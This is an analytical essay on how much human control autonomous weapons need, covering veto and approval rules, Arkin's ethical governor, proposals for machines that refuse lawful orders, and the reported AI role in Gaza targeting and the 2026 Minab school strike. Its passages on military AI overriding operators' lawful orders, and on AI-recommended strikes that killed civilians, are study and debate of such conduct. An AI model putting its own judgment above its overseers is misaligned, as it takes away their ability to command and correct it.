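Wesley and Poynton argue for less than full autonomy. They want commanders to be able to supervise and stop the system, and to remain legally accountable for it. In their view, requirements for direct human review should be strictest for systems that select human targets or operate in populated areas, while a ship's missile defences could have more freedom. They would ban autonomous nuclear launches and any system whose actions nobody can predict, audit or reconstruct. They acknowledge that Patriot batteries killed three allied aircrew in 2003, but think the deaths call for better testing, displays and command, and do not prove that a person must always take the final step.

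Any defence has to balance missed threats against wrongful strikes. Michael Santoro, a professor of management writing for the Modern War Institute (2026), thinks that political and military leaders should set this balance when they design the system, because operators under fire will set it inconsistently.

This argument is persuasive about values. A navy can decide in peacetime how many wrongful shots it would risk to stop one missile, and that decision shouldn't depend on who is on watch. But the right setting for the weapon also depends on how many of the tracks are real threats, which can change within minutes. Suppose the navy considers a missed missile ten times as bad as a wrongful shot. In the invented example, automatic fire would be wrong in quiet airspace, where the break-even figure was 47, and right in the raid, where it was far below one. A person or a machine therefore still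 has to recognise that a raid has begun.

### From control to command

A commander who approves an attack in advance needs to understand what they are approving. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a formal document for this, the advance control directive. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide. The military directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the conditions it can operate in, the missions it may carry out and the limits on them. It would also record the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and say who is responsible for what.

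Devitt treats signing the document as the last step of a longer process. The commander would first rehearse with the system in simulations that slow fast engagements down enough to think through each decision. Lawyers, engineers and people with operational experience would help work out what the weapon should do in each scenario. Devitt argues that if the commander received only partial or misleading information, the approval would not make them morally responsible, just as a badly informed patient has not really consented.

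Setting a weapon's limits before a mission lets people decide while they have time to think, which no last-second veto can do. But the commander must then foresee what the weapon might meet, and that is hard. Human-centred automation began from the objection that designers can't foresee everything. A commander who sets limits the night before a mission knows much more than a designer did ten years earlier, but still can't foresee everything.

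*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses the same phrase for a looser arrangement. It starts from mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them work out how. Devitt's directive sets out in advance what the machine may do in a range of scenarios. Hepworth and colleagues would instead give the machine the commander's intent and some limits, and let it choose its own actions. They think constant supervision defeats the purpose of autonomy and depends on radio links that an enemy can disrupt.

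### When the situation changes

Suppose a captain sets the ship's gun to fire automatically for ten minutes at anything approaching fast and low from the north. Six minutes later, a damaged friendly jet with a dead radio comes home, approaching fast and low from the north. The limits were sensible when the captain set them, but they don't distinguish this jet from a missile.

If the captain can still cancel the automatic mode, the jet may survive. But someone has to notice the problem and act before the gun fires, so a system approved in advance still relies on a human veto, with the same few seconds to use it.

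Devitt acknowledges this weakness. Research has found that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition can change quickly and in ways nobody planned for. War is at least as unpredictable, and Devitt cites the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who thought that no plan of operations could reach with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. An enemy will also try to make the plan fail, for example with cardboard cut-outs that a sensor might identify as a truck with 95% confidence.

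Devitt answers that commanders can restrict a machine to a small set of functions they can plan for, and that the machine can't depart from what they authorised. This makes it more predictable than a human subordinate. It also means that the gun in the example will keep following the captain's limits after the captain would have abandoned them.

Hepworth and colleagues avoid that rigidity by letting the machine adapt, and they give a fictional rescue as an example. An autonomous vehicle is carrying an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander has told it to keep under cover, and to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only acceptable detour adds 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but its message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves the decision when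 the vehicle is already partway along the new route.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working properly, and for an ambulance they're probably right, since stopping to wait for a signal could have killed the soldier. Relaxing a limit because of lost contact would be much more dangerous if the machine were armed. An armed vehicle might reach the edge of its permitted area, lose its radio link, and continue across because the commander wanted the target destroyed. The boundary would then have failed when nobody could enforce it. An enemy who could jam the link could also influence how much freedom the machine had.

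Santoro proposes a different safeguard, in which operators stop trying to correct individual shots and instead watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as a pattern of unexpected engagements. This could catch a recurring fault, but it wouldn't save the jet, because the first wrongful shot might be the first sign of trouble.

Santoro answers the objection that combat is too unpredictable for rules set in advance by arguing that unpredictability is just as hard on people. If a situation is too strange for a model trained on a great deal of operational data, a frightened operator with seconds to decide may do no better. This is a good reply when the operator and the machine have the same information, which is the case Santoro has in mind. It doesn't cover an operator who has just heard over another channel that a damaged jet is on its way home. The gun's computer doesn't have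 that information, and a veto is the operator's quickest way to use it.

Advance limits should therefore work best when they cover a small area for a short time, because less can change before they expire. A ship's gun covers a few kilometres, and its crew can renew or cancel the automatic mode from the same room. Wesley and Poynton's hour-long hunt for armoured vehicles leaves more time for an enemy crew to surrender, or for civilians to move into the area, while the system's description of a valid target stays the same.

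A commander can make the hunting system safer by having its permission lapse early or whenever it loses contact. The worst result is usually that some enemy vehicles escape. A ship under attack can't use this precaution as freely, because if the gun's permission lapses during a raid, the gun stops firing while missiles are still approaching.

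## The case for letting the machine stop an attack but not start one

Under a one-way veto, the weapon fires only if a person orders the shot and the machine's own check finds no reason to stop it. If the person gives no order, the weapon doesn't fire, so a one-way veto includes an approval rule.

This view differs from both earlier ones. Human-centred automation would not let a machine veto an action that a person had approved, and situation-adaptive autonomy sometimes lets the machine act because time has run out.

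### Why stopping differs from starting

When a person and a machine disagree about whether to attack, supporters prefer to hold fire because a commander can often attack later, while nobody can undo a wrongful killing. If a drone wrongly declines to bomb an enemy fuel truck, for example, the truck will probably be on the road again tomorrow, but the deaths from wrongly bombing a school bus are permanent.

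Suppose that an attack needs the consent of both a person and a machine, and that each approves 10% of wrongful attacks and 95% of justified ones (these figures are invented). If their errors are independent, both approve 1% of wrongful attacks (0.1 × 0.1) and about 90% of justified ones (0.95 × 0.95). If commanders resubmit each rejected attack once for a fresh decision by both, about 99% of justified attacks and 2% of wrongful ones eventually go ahead.

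The assumption that human and machine errors are independent is optimistic. A person and a computer given the same false radar track may well make the same mistake, and then the second consent adds little protection.

The moral argument also depends on having that second try. A ship's gun with six seconds to hit an incoming missile won't get one, and wrongly refusing to fire may kill the crew, which also can't be undone.

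*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) gives another reason for restraint. Soldiers who kill civilians often plead self-defence, but a robot has no life to protect, so its designers can and should make it put civilians' safety before its own survival. This argument applies more readily to an unmanned aircraft than to a ship's gun, which protects a crew, and Arkin and colleagues do allow robots to defend soldiers under attack.

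### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, led the work on a detailed design for a machine that checks attacks. The name "ethical governor" comes from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits. The software version sits between the program that proposes an attack and the controls that carry it out. It works in five steps:

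1. The robot's control program proposes a lethal action, such as bombing a convoy.
2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
3. It compares these with a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, the robot doesn't fire.
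4. It then looks for an obligation, meaning a rule in the mission's orders that requires an attack on this kind of target. Without one, the robot doesn't fire, even if nothing forbids the attack.
5. Finally, it searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. If even the best option does more damage than the target's importance allows, the robot doesn't fire.

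After a refusal, the robot continues its mission. The governor reports to the operator and the planning software which rule stopped the attack, so they can look for another approach.

Arkin's group tried this on a simulated unmanned aircraft. In one scenario, modelled on a 2006 event, the aircraft found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery inside the permitted zone. The governor blocked the attack because of the prohibition on striking near cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected a release point that would have damaged the hospital and selected one that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

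The group invented the weapon effects and damage limits. More importantly, the design assumes the robot can identify targets accurately. The simulations therefore show that the logic runs as intended, but they don't show whether a robot could tell fighters from mourners. In air defence, identification is usually the hard part. If the sensors misidentify a friendly jet as a missile, no prohibition applies and the governor allows the shot.

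### Overriding the governor

Arkin designed the governor for robots that might propose their own attacks. In a paper for the United Nations, he defines lethal autonomy as attacking a selected target without a person starting or confirming the attack. So the governor usually checks the machine's own proposals. It becomes a machine veto when the operator wants to fire and the governor blocks the attack.

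Arkin and colleagues think a robot has a duty to refuse unethical orders, but they also describe how people could override its refusal. They draw on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who allows people to override the laws of war only in the face of "imminent catastrophe". The operator first sees every rule the shot would break, with an explanation, and acknowledges each one. Two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must then authorise the shot separately. The system reports the override to lawyers in the US military and to international authorities. The robot then counts as an extension of the soldier, and the people who overrode it accept full responsibility.

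Stopping a shot is much easier, because one person can do it immediately, for any reason and without reading anything first. Arkin compared the control for stopping a shot to "a big red button" in an interview with Communications of the ACM.

| Governor | Operator | Result with the override | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the shot | Accepts the block | No shot | No shot |
| Blocks the shot | Insists on firing | The weapon can fire once two people authorise it | No shot |
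| Permits the shot | Does nothing | The robot fires | The robot fires |
| Permits the shot | Presses stop | No shot | No shot |

Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to leave out the override, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing". That would turn a soft block into a hard one, though the crew of a ship's gun would have no time to use the override.

Even without the override, the governor is not a strict one-way veto, because in the third row the robot fires when the operator does nothing. A strict one-way veto would also require the operator's approval before the robot fires.

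The design partly answers the complaint that nobody is responsible for a machine's refusal. Whoever writes a rule must take responsibility for its wording before anyone can use the rule. Before each mission, the operator must also read and accept every obligation, review any prohibitions that have changed since their training, and type their name to accept responsibility. Investigators can then trace who accepted responsibility, although a typed name doesn't prove that the person understood the rules.

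### A weapon that recognises a red cross

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, call Arkin's governor "maximally just" because it is designed to work out everything that is ethically permissible. They argue that such complicated reasoning creates more ways to make a fatal error, so they propose a "minimally just" weapon instead.

People choose the target through the normal military process. As the weapon approaches, its sensors check for a short list of things, such as a red cross, a protected building or a signal of surrender. If they detect one unexpectedly, the weapon aborts the strike. It doesn't weigh civilian harm against military gain, and it never picks its own target. This design is much closer to a pure one-way veto. Galliott and Scholz hope to prevent cases such as a missile hitting a Red Cross facility or a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge just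 as a passenger train crosses.

The word "unexpectedly" limits the veto to facts that the commander didn't have when giving the order. If planners already knew that the enemy had painted a red cross on an ammunition store, and had lawfully decided to attack it, the symbol would presumably not stop the weapon. This veto takes less authority from the commander than Arkin's governor does, since most commanders would want to call off the strike themselves if they could see the weapon's camera feed.

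An enemy could try putting red crosses on its tanks so that the weapon refuses to attack them. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is perfidy, which the laws of war forbid. The weapon would also log each refusal, and armed forces could check suspicious symbols with the Red Cross.

Someone could also disguise a real symbol. In one experiment, researchers put marks resembling wear and tear on a stop sign, and image-recognition software classed it as a speed-limit sign. Galliott and Scholz cite later work in which software that first locates a sign within a scene did not make this mistake, though they accept that more research is needed. Even so, a weapon that misses a disguised red cross does no worse than one that never looks for red crosses.

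False signs are a bigger problem for a defender. An air defence veto would have to look for something other than painted symbols, perhaps an airliner's transponder signal or a position on a published air route. If an enemy missile could imitate those, the veto would stop the defender from shooting it down. An army that calls off a strike because of a fake red cross can investigate and try again, but a ship may not survive the first time it is deceived.

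### The soldier's duty to refuse

Armed forces already give soldiers something like a one-way veto. A soldier may not start an attack on their own authority, but must refuse an order that is plainly criminal. Deccan Herald's *Trump has put the military in an impossible situation* recounts a case arising from the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, in which a US military court held that obeying an unlawful order is a crime only if the soldier knew it was unlawful or a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

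People don't always refuse unlawful orders. After US forces attacked a boat off Venezuela, they struck the survivors. Legal analysts called the second strike clearly unlawful, and *The Duty to Disobey Unlawful Orders* (Orpett, Rosenblatt and Vokey, 2025) asks why the military complied. Supporters of a machine veto can point out that concern for a career can't keep software from blocking a strike.

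But someone has to define an unlawful order for the software. Maurer (2026) argues in *Congress Must Define 'Unlawful Order' Under Military Law* that American law leaves this so unclear that commanders risk giving such orders and troops risk obeying them. Countries also differ. Grimal and Pollard write in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* that American soldiers may disobey only clearly unlawful orders, while German practice also requires orders to respect human dignity and be of "use for service". Two allied ships running the same software might therefore need different refusal rules.

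The duty to disobey is an even poorer guide in air defence. A captain who mistakes an airliner for a bomber and orders the crew to shoot it down has not given a manifestly unlawful order, so a machine that refused only manifestly unlawful orders would obey.

Grimal and Pollard would go further and have a future military AI refuse even lawful orders that arise from human error. Their proposed system would use several simple modules, each making one determination, and would check for motives such as revenge or self-preservation. They compare it to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which lowers the nose when a pilot has raised it too far. However, no instrument measures revenge the way an anti-stall system measures an angle. Refusing an order because it was motivated by self-preservation would also be odd in missile defence, which is largely meant to keep the defenders alive. Grimal and Pollard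 note that a faulty anti-stall system led to the grounding of the Boeing 737 Max in 2019.

### Law-following AI

The refusal rules discussed so far are short and specific. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much broader rule, under which the AI agents that governments use would refuse illegal orders in general, and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. An agent is an AI system that can carry out tasks on a computer by itself. The proposed agents would read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language, so nobody would have to translate the law into logical rules as Arkin did.

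Their military example is a story set in 2032. A president losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill the rival candidate. The agents hack the candidate's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A human soldier would have had a duty to refuse the order.

O'Keefe and colleagues worry about what happens when such soldiers are no longer needed. A leader who wants to seize power currently needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. AI agents built only for loyalty would remove that obstacle, and they would have no fear of prison.

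This is a strong argument for a machine veto over orders that someone plans in secret and has days to carry out. In such cases, unlike in missile defence, the agent has time to research the law and consult a lawyer, and a wrongful refusal delays an operation that a person can still review.

The proposal also doesn't settle which laws an agent must follow or how sure it must be that an order breaks them. The president has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and O’Keefe and colleagues ask whether a statute requiring agents to reject some of those interpretations would intrude on that authority. If the agents must accept them, the president's lawyers could clear the killing in the story by declaring it lawful. If the agents follow the courts instead, a single judge might change the behaviour of every agent. O’Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such disputes to randomly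 chosen panels of judges. As with a private vendor's refusals, whoever sets the rule gains power over the people who give the orders.

### Weighing lives against military advantage

An attack can be illegal even if it hits the right target. The laws of war forbid attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage, and this comparison is very hard to automate. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that "military advantage" is hard to calculate in the abstract. It is equally hard to define when civilians are involved closely enough in the fighting to become lawful targets.

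Arkin's governor handles the comparison with a lookup table. Each target has an importance from 1 to 5, and each level allows a certain amount of collateral damage, from none at level 1 to high at level 5. The table makes decisions consistent, but someone still has to decide whether a convoy is a 2 or a 4, and that decision requires most of the judgement. The governor only applies that person's rating.

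Galliott and Scholz avoid the problem by leaving proportionality to people. Their weapon would abort for a marked hospital but would continue towards an apartment building full of families if nothing on its list appeared. The check is still worth having because it protects the hospital, but passing it is weak evidence that an attack is lawful.

Missile defence usually involves less weighing, because an incoming missile carries no passengers.

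### When a check becomes permission

An officer under pressure may forget how little the machine checks, take the lack of a veto as approval, and stop looking for problems. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft similarly complains that officers who approve AI-generated targets ratify recommendations "whose premises they cannot inspect". Galliott and Scholz's later chapter, *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (2020), lists "complacency and responsibility transfer" among the potential consequences of their own proposal.

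In the invented example, a careful person working alone approved 10% of wrongful attacks, and adding the machine cut this to 1%. If the person relaxes and approves half of all wrongful attacks, 5% get past both. If the person approves everything, 10% get through, which is no better than the careful person working alone.

Supporters can reply that the design should keep the person's decision separate from the machine's check. A narrow checker could display nothing when it finds no problem, so operators would have no sign of approval to rely on. Arkin's typed signatures similarly remind operators that the responsibility is theirs. Neither measure guarantees careful thought, but both make it harder to claim afterwards that the machine approved the attack.

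The human veto also covers more than legality. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Autonomous Weapons and the Significance of Choosing Not to Use Force* discusses Walzer's stories of soldiers who could lawfully have shot an enemy but chose not to. A legality check would not have stopped those shots. Arkin's governor is a poor fit for this kind of restraint, because the robot must attack any target that passes every check unless the operator intervenes.

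### Refusing when in doubt

Too much caution can also harm people. O'Keefe and colleagues warn in their workshop report that a weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target could endanger the allies relying on it. The size of this risk depends on what the machine does when it is uncertain, which differs sharply between the two designs.

Arkin's governor blocks an attack unless the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, while Galliott and Scholz's minimally just weapon allows one unless it recognises something protected. Suppose a ship's radar picks up a fast, low object that the computer can't classify, and the captain orders the crew to fire. A check built on Arkin's principle would block the shot, while one built on Galliott and Scholz's would allow it unless the object showed some sign of being an airliner.

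The second rule is much safer for the ship, and it is probably the only kind of hard block a crew under missile attack could accept. But it doesn't protect friendly or civilian aircraft that can't identify themselves. The damaged jet with a dead radio would send no signal for the machine to recognise, so its survival would still depend on the captain.

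## The case that a chance to veto is not enough

Supporters of meaningful human control think a veto rule often leaves too little time to identify a target. A captain can save a friendly jet whose radio has failed only by working out what it is before the gun fires. An operator with a stop button and four seconds can stop the gun, but may not have enough time to find a reason to do so.

### Five levels of control

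Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, ranks weapons by how much thinking a person does before an attack.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack | The standard to aim for |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person deliberates and can reject the whole list |
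| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks it with no person involved | Unacceptable |

Sharkey's level 3 requires a person to approve an attack, while level 4 only gives a person the chance to veto it. At level 1, he wants the commander to know what is happening around the target at the time of the attack, including anything that has changed since it was planned. The commander also needs time to consider whether the attack is necessary and whom it might harm, and a quick way to call it off.

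Sharkey's objection to level 4 draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. A short countdown forces the operator to think fast, and people who think fast tend to suppress doubts, look for confirmation and overlook missing evidence. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) makes a similar argument about software that recommends targets. People can easily see the recommendation, but finding reasons to reject it takes effort, so they judge as if the visible information were all there is.

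If a console labels a track "anti-ship missile", the operator may take radio silence as confirmation, because missiles don't answer calls. A jet with a dead radio would be just as silent, but nothing on the display prompts the operator to consider that possibility.

Sharkey rejects level 3 because of automation bias: people who only approve a machine's choices come to trust them and stop looking for contrary evidence. He therefore doesn't think that replacing a veto rule with an approval rule is enough, although he thinks the veto rule has an additional defect.

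### When nobody answers

Another defect of a veto is that the attack goes ahead if the operator doesn't object, even when the operator is watching closely but is still unsure. Sharkey argues that this reverses a presumption in the laws of war, under which soldiers who are unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one.

How much this matters depends on how often the machine is wrong and whether there will be another chance to attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine proposes 1,000 attacks, 100 of them wrongful, and the operator fails to respond to one in twenty. If the lapses are random, they let five wrongful attacks through under the veto rule. Under the approval rule, they let none through but hold up 45 justified attacks. In a bombing campaign, planners can propose those 45 again an hour later, so the approval rule is clearly better.

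In a missile raid, perhaps only ten of the 1,000 tracks would be harmless. The same lapses would then cause one wrongful shot in every two raids under the veto rule, but would let about 50 missiles through in each raid under the approval rule. The argument from silence is therefore strong for weapons that search for targets but weak for a ship under attack.

### Three jobs for the person

Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, accept a version of this distinction. They start by identifying three roles for the person. The person is a fail-safe who catches the machine's errors before they kill civilians, someone a court or a superior can hold to account, and a moral agent, so that a decision to kill comes from someone who can grasp what it means.

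These roles have different requirements. A fail-safe has to be present at the end, with enough time and information to notice a mistake. A commander could become accountable hours earlier, by choosing to use the weapon while knowing its faults. It is harder to say whether a commander can also act as a moral agent that early, since he or she would be weighing the lives of people who have not yet appeared on any screen.

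Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a high level of human control by default and let states agree on exceptions. They think a veto can be enough for purely defensive systems that target objects, such as Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome rocket defence. Rockets would land before a person could deliberate over each shot.

The weakness of this exception is that "aimed at objects" describes what the designers intended. Patriot is also a defensive system, and it killed three allied aircrew in 2003 because it classed their aircraft as missiles. The exception is safest where no aircraft carrying people flies like the expected target. That is probably true of short-range rockets over a closed border area, but it may not be true of low, fast radar tracks near a busy airfield.

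### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that began using it in 2013. The group argued that a weapon under no human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses a button whenever the computer indicates a target isn't really controlling anything. The word "meaningful" distinguishes real control from this kind of button-pressing, but it doesn't specify how much control is enough.

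DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the term "in the loop" also sets no threshold for how much a person must contribute to a decision, and that it encourages officials to add a person somewhere and consider the matter settled. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for targeting. But American diplomats refused even the words "human control" at treaty talks in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

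The best-known attempt to define meaningful human control comes from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who set two conditions in 2018. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for the results.

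A hypothetical engagement shows how an operator can have a chance to veto without enough time to judge the target. A ship's gun is in automatic mode when the console identifies an object as an anti-ship missile, leaving the lieutenant on watch four seconds to veto. The lieutenant checks the object's speed and height, but is still checking its heading when the gun fires at what is in fact a small civilian jet.

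The captain had a reason not to shoot at civilian aircraft, but the gun's computer used only speed, height and heading. The gun would have fired at anything with those values, whether or not it carried passengers. The captain's reason could affect the outcome only through the lieutenant, who ran out of time, so the engagement fails the tracking condition.

The system may still meet the tracing condition. Suppose the captain had read the trial reports, knew that the computer sometimes confused small jets with missiles, and switched to automatic anyway. The captain then understood the system and the responsibility that came with using it, so there is someone to answer for the deaths, even though nobody on the ship had a real chance to prevent them once the countdown began.

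A longer veto window would help with tracking, but so would a machine veto. If the computer also checked for an airliner's or a private jet's transponder signal, and held fire when it found one, the gun would respond to the captain's reason without anyone touching the console. Sharkey wants a person to think before each attack, but a machine could meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition by itself in the final seconds, provided that someone had built the right reasons into it.

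### Blame without control

After the jet goes down, investigators will find from the log that the console was working and that the lieutenant had four seconds to press the stop button. They could easily conclude that the lieutenant failed to act.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, she argues, the nearest operator of an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the startled crew stalled the aircraft. Public discussion focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on a design that had left them little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in the worst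 conditions.

van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, apply the idea to a car that suddenly hands a difficult traffic situation to its driver. The driver becomes a scapegoat for the designers, because someone without time or awareness of the situation was never in control.

A useless veto can therefore be worse than none, because the inquiry can blame the lieutenant who didn't press the stop button. Without the button, it would have had to look at the captain who chose automatic mode, or at the officials who bought a gun that can't recognise a small jet.

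Fear of blame can also discourage an operator from using a veto. Amoroso and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that an official who overrides automated advice will take the blame if the override goes wrong, while one who accepts bad advice can blame the machine. This argument concerns what operators expect before an accident, whereas Elish's concerns what happens to them afterward. An operator could easily go along with the machine for fear of blame and then be blamed anyway.

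### Measuring the person's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a person contributes. Their measure of human responsibility is the share of the outcome that the machine's output doesn't already determine:

Responsibility = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome (whether the weapon fires), and Y is the machine's classification. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for something certain. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the classification. If we can always predict the outcome from the classification, H(Z|Y) is zero and so is the person's share.

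Suppose that the machine classes half of all tracks as targets and half as harmless, and that the operator is equally likely to depart from it either way. H(Z) is then one bit, and the person's share depends only on how often the outcome matches the machine's classification:

| How often the outcome matches the machine | Person's share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% |

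The last row shows that the formula doesn't distinguish good judgement from random choice, since an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100%. Douer and Meyer avoid this problem in their weapon example by assuming a rational operator who knows how good the machine is and combines its classification with independent information.

Even in that favourable case, the person's share of responsibility is often small. It drops below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from harmless objects, and is close to zero when the machine is three times as good. The share is larger when the person and the designers disagree strongly about how bad each mistake would be, because a rational operator then has reason to go against a better detector. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a person in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

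They also find that approval and veto rules can give the person the same share. In their model, the person always decides, and the rules differ only in whether carrying out the decision takes an action. This does not undermine Sharkey's ranking of level 3 above level 4, because the model ignores time, and the two rules lead to different outcomes only when the person answers late or not at all.

A low share also doesn't prove that a veto is worthless. If the machine classes 500 of 1,000 tracks as targets and the operator stops one of those shots, the operator's share is about 1%, even though that shot might have been at an airliner. The measure averages over all outcomes and counts every shot equally, so it is better at detecting an operator who never changes anything than at valuing a rare veto that saves lives.

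### A hundred targets a day

The most damaging objection to fixing the problem by making silence mean "no" is that approval can be as meaningless as a veto if there are too many targets to check.

Amoroso and colleagues take their main example from reports about Israel's use of AI in Gaza. The magazines +972 and Local Call quoted anonymous members of the Israeli military on two systems, Habsora and Lavender, that generated possible bombing targets for people to approve or reject. One source said that the targeting division had gone from generating 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Another described spending about 20 seconds on each target marked by Lavender, mainly to check that it was a man, and compared the human role to a "rubber stamp".

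According to the same reporting, the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, sometimes marking people with only a loose connection to a militant group or none at all. Checking that the target is male would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man with no connection to the group. These accounts come from unnamed sources, and Amoroso and colleagues treat them as allegations. If they are accurate, a person approved each bombing, but this step removed very few of the errors.

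The targets themselves did not require a decision in 20 seconds. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent scarcity of time, as when a missile is on its way, from induced scarcity, which commanders create by making people keep pace with a machine. In Gaza, one source complained that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that an armed force can't use time pressure it has chosen to create as an excuse for a poor check.

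### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* puts the toll at over 170, mostly students. The association also cites a New York Times report, sourced to US officials, that an American investigation had found the United States responsible.

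American officials have confirmed that they used AI in the campaign. The Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven helped pick and rank around 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*. That averages one every 86 seconds, but it doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, since many teams can work at once and some may have started before the war. Stanley (2026) testified for the Pentagon before the House Armed Services Committee that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours.

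AI's part in the strike on the school is much less certain. Common Dreams reported that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. In July, lawmakers were still demanding the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

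The most specific account comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan (2026) summarises it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The review reportedly found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI contributed to the strike. Erfan's headline goes further than the reported findings, which include overreliance on AI as only one of four causes.

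Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, was stating his belief rather than recounting what happened. As of October 23, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, and AI's role was unresolved.

The campaign is known to have used Maven to choose targets. The claims that Maven recommended the school and that overreliance on AI contributed to the strike rest on press accounts of a review the Pentagon has not released. Nobody has publicly established who approved the target, what that person saw or how much time they had.

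If the account of outdated imagery is right, more time alone might not have saved the children. An officer who studied an old picture for an hour still would not have seen what had changed since it was taken. People working from the same file could also have made this mistake without any AI.

The strike was part of the background to a September 16 hearing in Washington before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, all from advocacy groups, research institutes or a university. They could explain why human approval might not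 amount to real control, but none appeared as an officer who had handled the Minab target. The hearing is evidence that this worry is now widespread, but it adds little about what went wrong at the school.

### What real approval requires

Supporters of meaningful human control reply that a click under these conditions is not real approval, which requires time to think, information to judge the machine's answer, and the power to refuse. Amoroso and colleagues say that decision-makers must be able to assess whether the software's findings are true, form a considered judgement about its recommendation, estimate the attack's effects, and filter out bad advice. They recommend building systems that slow people down before high-stakes decisions, making clear who is responsible for what, and training operators in scepticism as well as procedure.

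If a careful check took 30 minutes, checking 100 targets a day would take 50 hours of work, or about seven officers on eight-hour shifts. A commander who won't provide them has to accept fewer targets. This is a reasonable tradeoff for a planned bombing campaign, and supporters would say that it is the purpose of the rule.

A faster machine doesn't necessarily give people more time, either. Amoroso and colleagues consider AI that detects nuclear launches. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. Even a very accurate system could occasionally report an attack that isn't happening, and believing a false report would be so terrible that officials would have to verify every alarm. The checking could use up all the time gained by detecting launches earlier.

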